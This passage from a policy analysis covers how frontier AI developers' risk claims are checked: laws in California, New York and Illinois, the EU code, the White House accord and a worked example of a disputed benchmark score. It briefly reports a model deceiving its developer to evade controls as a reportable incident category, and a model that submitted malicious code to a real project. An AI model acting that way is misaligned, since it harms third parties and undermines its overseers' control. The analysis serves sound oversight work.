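A supervisory body could confirm that an evaluator had followed its procedures, but to judge whether a "low risk" verdict was right, it would need the same rare expertise and confidential evidence as the original audit.

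Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, in both directions. Such a rule would have kept the evaluator in job talks from joining Anthropic straight after assessing it. A long period would exclude many of the people who know the most, because there are few places outside the leading developers to learn how to train the largest models. In December 2026, a four-year rule would still bar someone who left OpenAI in January 2023, before the company released GPT-4. A shorter ban that covered only the former employer and its direct competitors, with full disclosure of older jobs, would exclude fewer experts.

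The main weakness of government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is that politics can influence their work. A government may be a large customer of the company it tests or want that company to beat foreign rivals, and a new administration can change what its testers look for. Government testers' reports would be more convincing if a nongovernmental team examined the same models.

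### The shortage of experts

All of these remedies need more qualified people than the field has. METR has stationed six evaluators at Anthropic. Stationing six at each of six developers would take 36 people, about as many as METR's entire staff. A second team to repeat their work and a supervisor to inspect both teams would compete for the same specialists, whom developers can usually pay more.

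Narrower audits need fewer people. METR's November assessment took about 27.5 person-weeks. Answering the same question at six developers twice a year would take about 330 person-weeks, or about seven people working full-time. Rerunning a fixed benchmark takes less specialised skill than judging a risk report, so a regulator could start with random assignment and repeat checks for benchmark scores. The scarce specialists could then work on the judgements that nobody can yet standardise.

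## What do laws and agreements require, and what is missing?

A regulator can assign auditors or order repeat tests only if a law gives it the power. By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had rules for developers of the most advanced models. Of the three states, only Illinois had passed a requirement for outside audits, which takes effect in 2028.

### Three state laws

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions. Their laws cover any "frontier model", one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to companies that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

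The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They can include all of this in a system card. The law doesn't require an outsider to check any of it.

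The law does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold. If the state had a 20% chance of proving a statement false, the maximum fine would cost the developer $200,000 on average, so it would deter only a developer that expected to gain less than that from the statement.

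Many published figures fall outside the ban. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and an inflated programming score is unrelated to harm of that kind. The ban also doesn't cover claims about models below the compute threshold, which may include most of the Claude models released in 2026, since Anthropic put their training at under 10²⁶ operations. Developers supply the compute figure themselves, so whether the law applies can depend on another self-reported number. The act requires California's Department of Technology to consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions each year.

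Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Most kinds of incident count only if they result in death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Claude Mythos 5's submission of malicious code to a real software project in July 2026 would probably not have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the model was deceiving a stranger rather than its developer. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, which Bachman used to obtain universities' ticket scans.

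New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) contains no audit requirement and no section on whistleblowers, but it creates an office that can add reporting and publication requirements. That office could perhaps require developers to disclose the harness and token budget behind a risk score without a new law.

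### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the first to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the act that covers frameworks, release reports and misleading statements. The auditor could examine whether a published risk figure was misleading, but doesn't have to rerun any tests.

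The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes and copies. An auditor who can't copy a log of several thousand test runs has to do all the analysis in the developer's office and can't show the evidence to a second expert.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still withhold what the act allows it to redact. The attorney general, who decides whether to sue, may therefore know less than the auditor.

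The act also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help people compare figures across developers, but they could not recalculate a score from a summary.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test models that pose "systemic risk" but does not require them to involve outsiders, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, calls for external testing, but signing it is voluntary. Developers can show that they comply with the act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

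Signatories to the code promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must create no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks beyond a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The reference model can be one that was on sale before the code appeared, even if no outsider had tested it.

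A developer therefore runs the benchmarks that are used to help decide whether it needs an outside check, and low scores help it avoid one. The code tells developers to allow for measurement error with a wide safety margin, but it doesn't say how wide. If two equally capable models each answer a different set of 200 questions and get about half right, their scores will differ by five percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance. A margin wide enough to ignore such gaps would also hide a real improvement of five points.

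The second exception applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few qualified evaluators are available, developers may have good reason to use this exception often.

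When neither exception applies, the code gives evaluators better terms than many have had: adequate computing power, relevant information such as past test results, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, whereas Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

The public sees much less than the regulator can. Signatories publish summaries of their risk reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. But the EU's AI Office can ask for detailed records of evaluations and a description of the model's architecture. Developers must keep these records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

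The Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation.

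Using these powers takes staff. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They expected the systemic-risk rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
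|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories with systemic-risk models, a status the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they report | Risk framework, release reports, internal-use risks, and incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | As in New York, plus a yearly audit | Framework and model reports, and incidents within 2 to 15 days |
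| Who checks | No outside checker required | No outside checker required | An auditor the developer hires, from 2028 | External evaluators, with two exceptions, and the AI Office |
| Checker's access | None specified | None specified | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Adequate access to the model, usually for at least 20 business days |
| What is published | Framework and release reports, with redactions | Same | Also a redacted audit report | Summaries, where necessary |
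| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million for misleading the Commission |

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to several, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

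By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The companies set no date for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December. The auditor may also start a month before the minimum standards exist. The White House published the dates on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks. The public call for evaluators that the EU code gives as an example lasts about as long.

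Desai objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who can carry them out, but the objection is valid. A company could keep its promise either by hiring a team to test its models for months or by paying for a short review of its paperwork. The pledges are voluntary, so breaking one would not in itself be illegal.

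### A confidential testing framework

The federal government also tests models under arrangements that outsiders can't read. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Certain operators of critical infrastructure would also get early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

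The order led to a voluntary framework for reviewing models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups urged the president on 9 September to publish it. The administration was still refusing in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

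There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, and some of the methods may be classified. Those reasons don't justify withholding which models the government reviews, how long it has to review them, or whether a model can fail. Without these details, customers learn very little from a developer's statement that the government has tested its model.

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If the government can block a model in practice, developers and the public need to know what evidence the government relies on.

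### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give federal testing a legal basis, but none had passed by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

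Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike METR, these evaluators would not need the company's permission to stay. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have started around June 2028, five months after the Illinois audit requirement.

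### Rules in other countries

Most governments have no leading developer within their borders, so they depend more on figures from abroad. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty such jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil. They found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 provide for assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count in both groups because they offer a choice.

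Only six of the 136 are in binding law, and two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's framework act. The paper's abstract mentions only the EU, which conflicts with its detailed count. The totals also count a sentence in a national strategy the same as a legal duty, so they are a better guide to what governments have written down than to how closely anyone checks developers.

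Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute has found serious problems in leading models, but it tests only what companies agree to submit and can't order companies to change anything.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a review of 24 countries, found that most were weaker on verification and accountability than on setting up institutions. Fewer than 30%, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

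### The parts of a working system

A system for checking developers' figures needs at least ten parts. Most of them exist somewhere, but no jurisdiction has all ten in full.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right of access | Illinois auditors from 2028, and the EU's AI Office | A right for other outside evaluators |
| Common definitions | Shared terms in the three states, and EU criteria for valid and reproducible tests | A standard way to report a score with its harness and budget |
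| Preserved logs | Ten years for EU evaluation records, five for material redacted under the state laws | An explicit duty to keep a log of every run |
| Protected hidden tests | The EU code's ban on storing or analysing evaluators' test runs without permission | A way to confirm that developers obey it, and a similar rule in the states |
| Secure facilities | Company premises and government institutes | Shared facilities with agreed rules for containing models |
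| Protection for good-faith testers | The EU code's limits on retaliation against evaluators | Similar protection in the three state laws |
| Whistleblower channels | California and Illinois, mainly for safety staff | A section in New York's law, and cover for embedded evaluators |
| Incident reports | All three states and the EU code | A duty in the states to report near misses |
| Route for publishing disagreement | Redacted audit reports in Illinois, and contracts such as METR's with Anthropic | A general legal right to publish over a developer's objection |
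| Penalties | All three states and the AI Act | State fines large enough to deter a big company |

Good-faith testers need protection because their search for weaknesses can look like an attack, and a developer could close their accounts or threaten to sue. People placed inside companies may not have the protection that California and Illinois give employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, are not Anthropic employees.

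### One disputed score

Suppose that in March 2028 the imaginary developer from the earlier example announces its score of 62% on 150 hacking tasks, below its 70% threshold for extra safeguards. A nonprofit then tries 150 similar tasks through the public interface, with a larger token budget, and gets 74%. The gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably not due to luck, but the larger budget or the choice of tasks could explain it.

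The state laws let each developer define its own thresholds and tests, so they don't determine which score counts. The EU code would be more useful here because it calls for developers to match the effort of realistic attackers. This developer would therefore have to justify its smaller budget.

The nonprofit can't demand the developer's logs, and the developer could close the nonprofit's account if its hacking tests broke the terms of use. Nobody has to file an incident report, since a test score hasn't injured anyone.

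An Illinois auditor could ask for the logs, but perhaps not soon. If the last audit ended in February 2028, the next might not finish until February 2029, and the developer would then have 30 days to publish the findings. The developer might have replaced the model by then.

Suppose the developer had run the test four times with slightly different harnesses, scored 62%, 70%, 74% and 76%, and published only the lowest. Illinois requires the developer to keep an unredacted copy of anything it published with redactions, but does not expressly require it to keep unpublished results. If the developer had deleted the other three results, the auditor might learn of them only from an employee. The act would protect a member of the safety team who spoke up, but an engineer elsewhere in the company would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

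To judge whether 62% or 74% was more accurate, the auditor would want to run the nonprofit's tasks on a closed network, using a version of the model without safeguards, and prevent the developer from keeping the questions. The Illinois act gives the auditor a right to "materials", which may not include a right to run the model. The act also doesn't provide a secure place for the test or protect the questions.

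The auditor could still report that the developer had departed from its framework. The developer might redact the four scores, citing public safety, if it described what it had removed and why. If the attorney general sued, the developer would argue that 62% was a real result and that it had acted in good faith. But publishing the lowest of four scores without mentioning the others would be hard to defend as reasonable.

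Even if the state proved two violations, one for the misleading statement and one for ignoring the framework, the fines could not exceed $4 million. If adding safeguards would have delayed the release and lost the developer $20 million in sales, skipping them would still have left it at least $16 million better off.

### Objections to mandatory checks

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues' low estimate for a deeper audit is $1 million, which would be 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. Staff time would add to that, but the total should still be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

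How much a check delays a release depends on the kind of check. The Illinois audit is annual and doesn't hold up a release. External tests under the EU code can run alongside the developer's own. Advance approval, as in the MONITOR Act, is more likely to create a queue. If a regulator could review two models at a time and needed a month for each, it would finish 24 a year. If six developers each submitted six models a year, it would receive 36, and the backlog would grow by one model a month. Exempting minor updates would help, although someone would have to check the developer's claim that an update was minor.

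Leaks are a serious danger because evaluators may handle trade secrets and models that lack safeguards. Illinois addresses this by letting developers restrict copying, which somewhat reduces the quality of the audit. A better rule would let the auditor make working copies that stay in a locked room at the company, where a second auditor could read them. A cryptographic fingerprint of the files would show whether anyone had changed them before the second auditor read them.

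False reassurance is harder to prevent. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. The Illinois audit makes this mistake easy because it mainly tests whether a developer followed its own framework. Stelling and colleagues found that many of these frameworks are weak, so a developer could pass its audit by following a weak one. The act requires the auditor to describe its methods, which will help careful readers. Requiring an assessment of the framework itself would help more, but auditors would need an agreed standard for it.

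Critics also fear that mandatory checks would entrench large firms. The same $1 million audit would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 0.2% at one with $500 million, the threshold in the state laws. Those laws exempt companies below the threshold from most duties, but business customers may start to expect audits from everyone. Desai acknowledges that those audits must be affordable for smaller developers.

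MultiState reports that OpenAI supports the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. A large company might well favour rules that it can afford more easily than its rivals, but a common standard would also spare small companies the cost of following many different laws. That cost is a growing problem according to Levi and colleagues, who describe an emerging patchwork of state rules. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.
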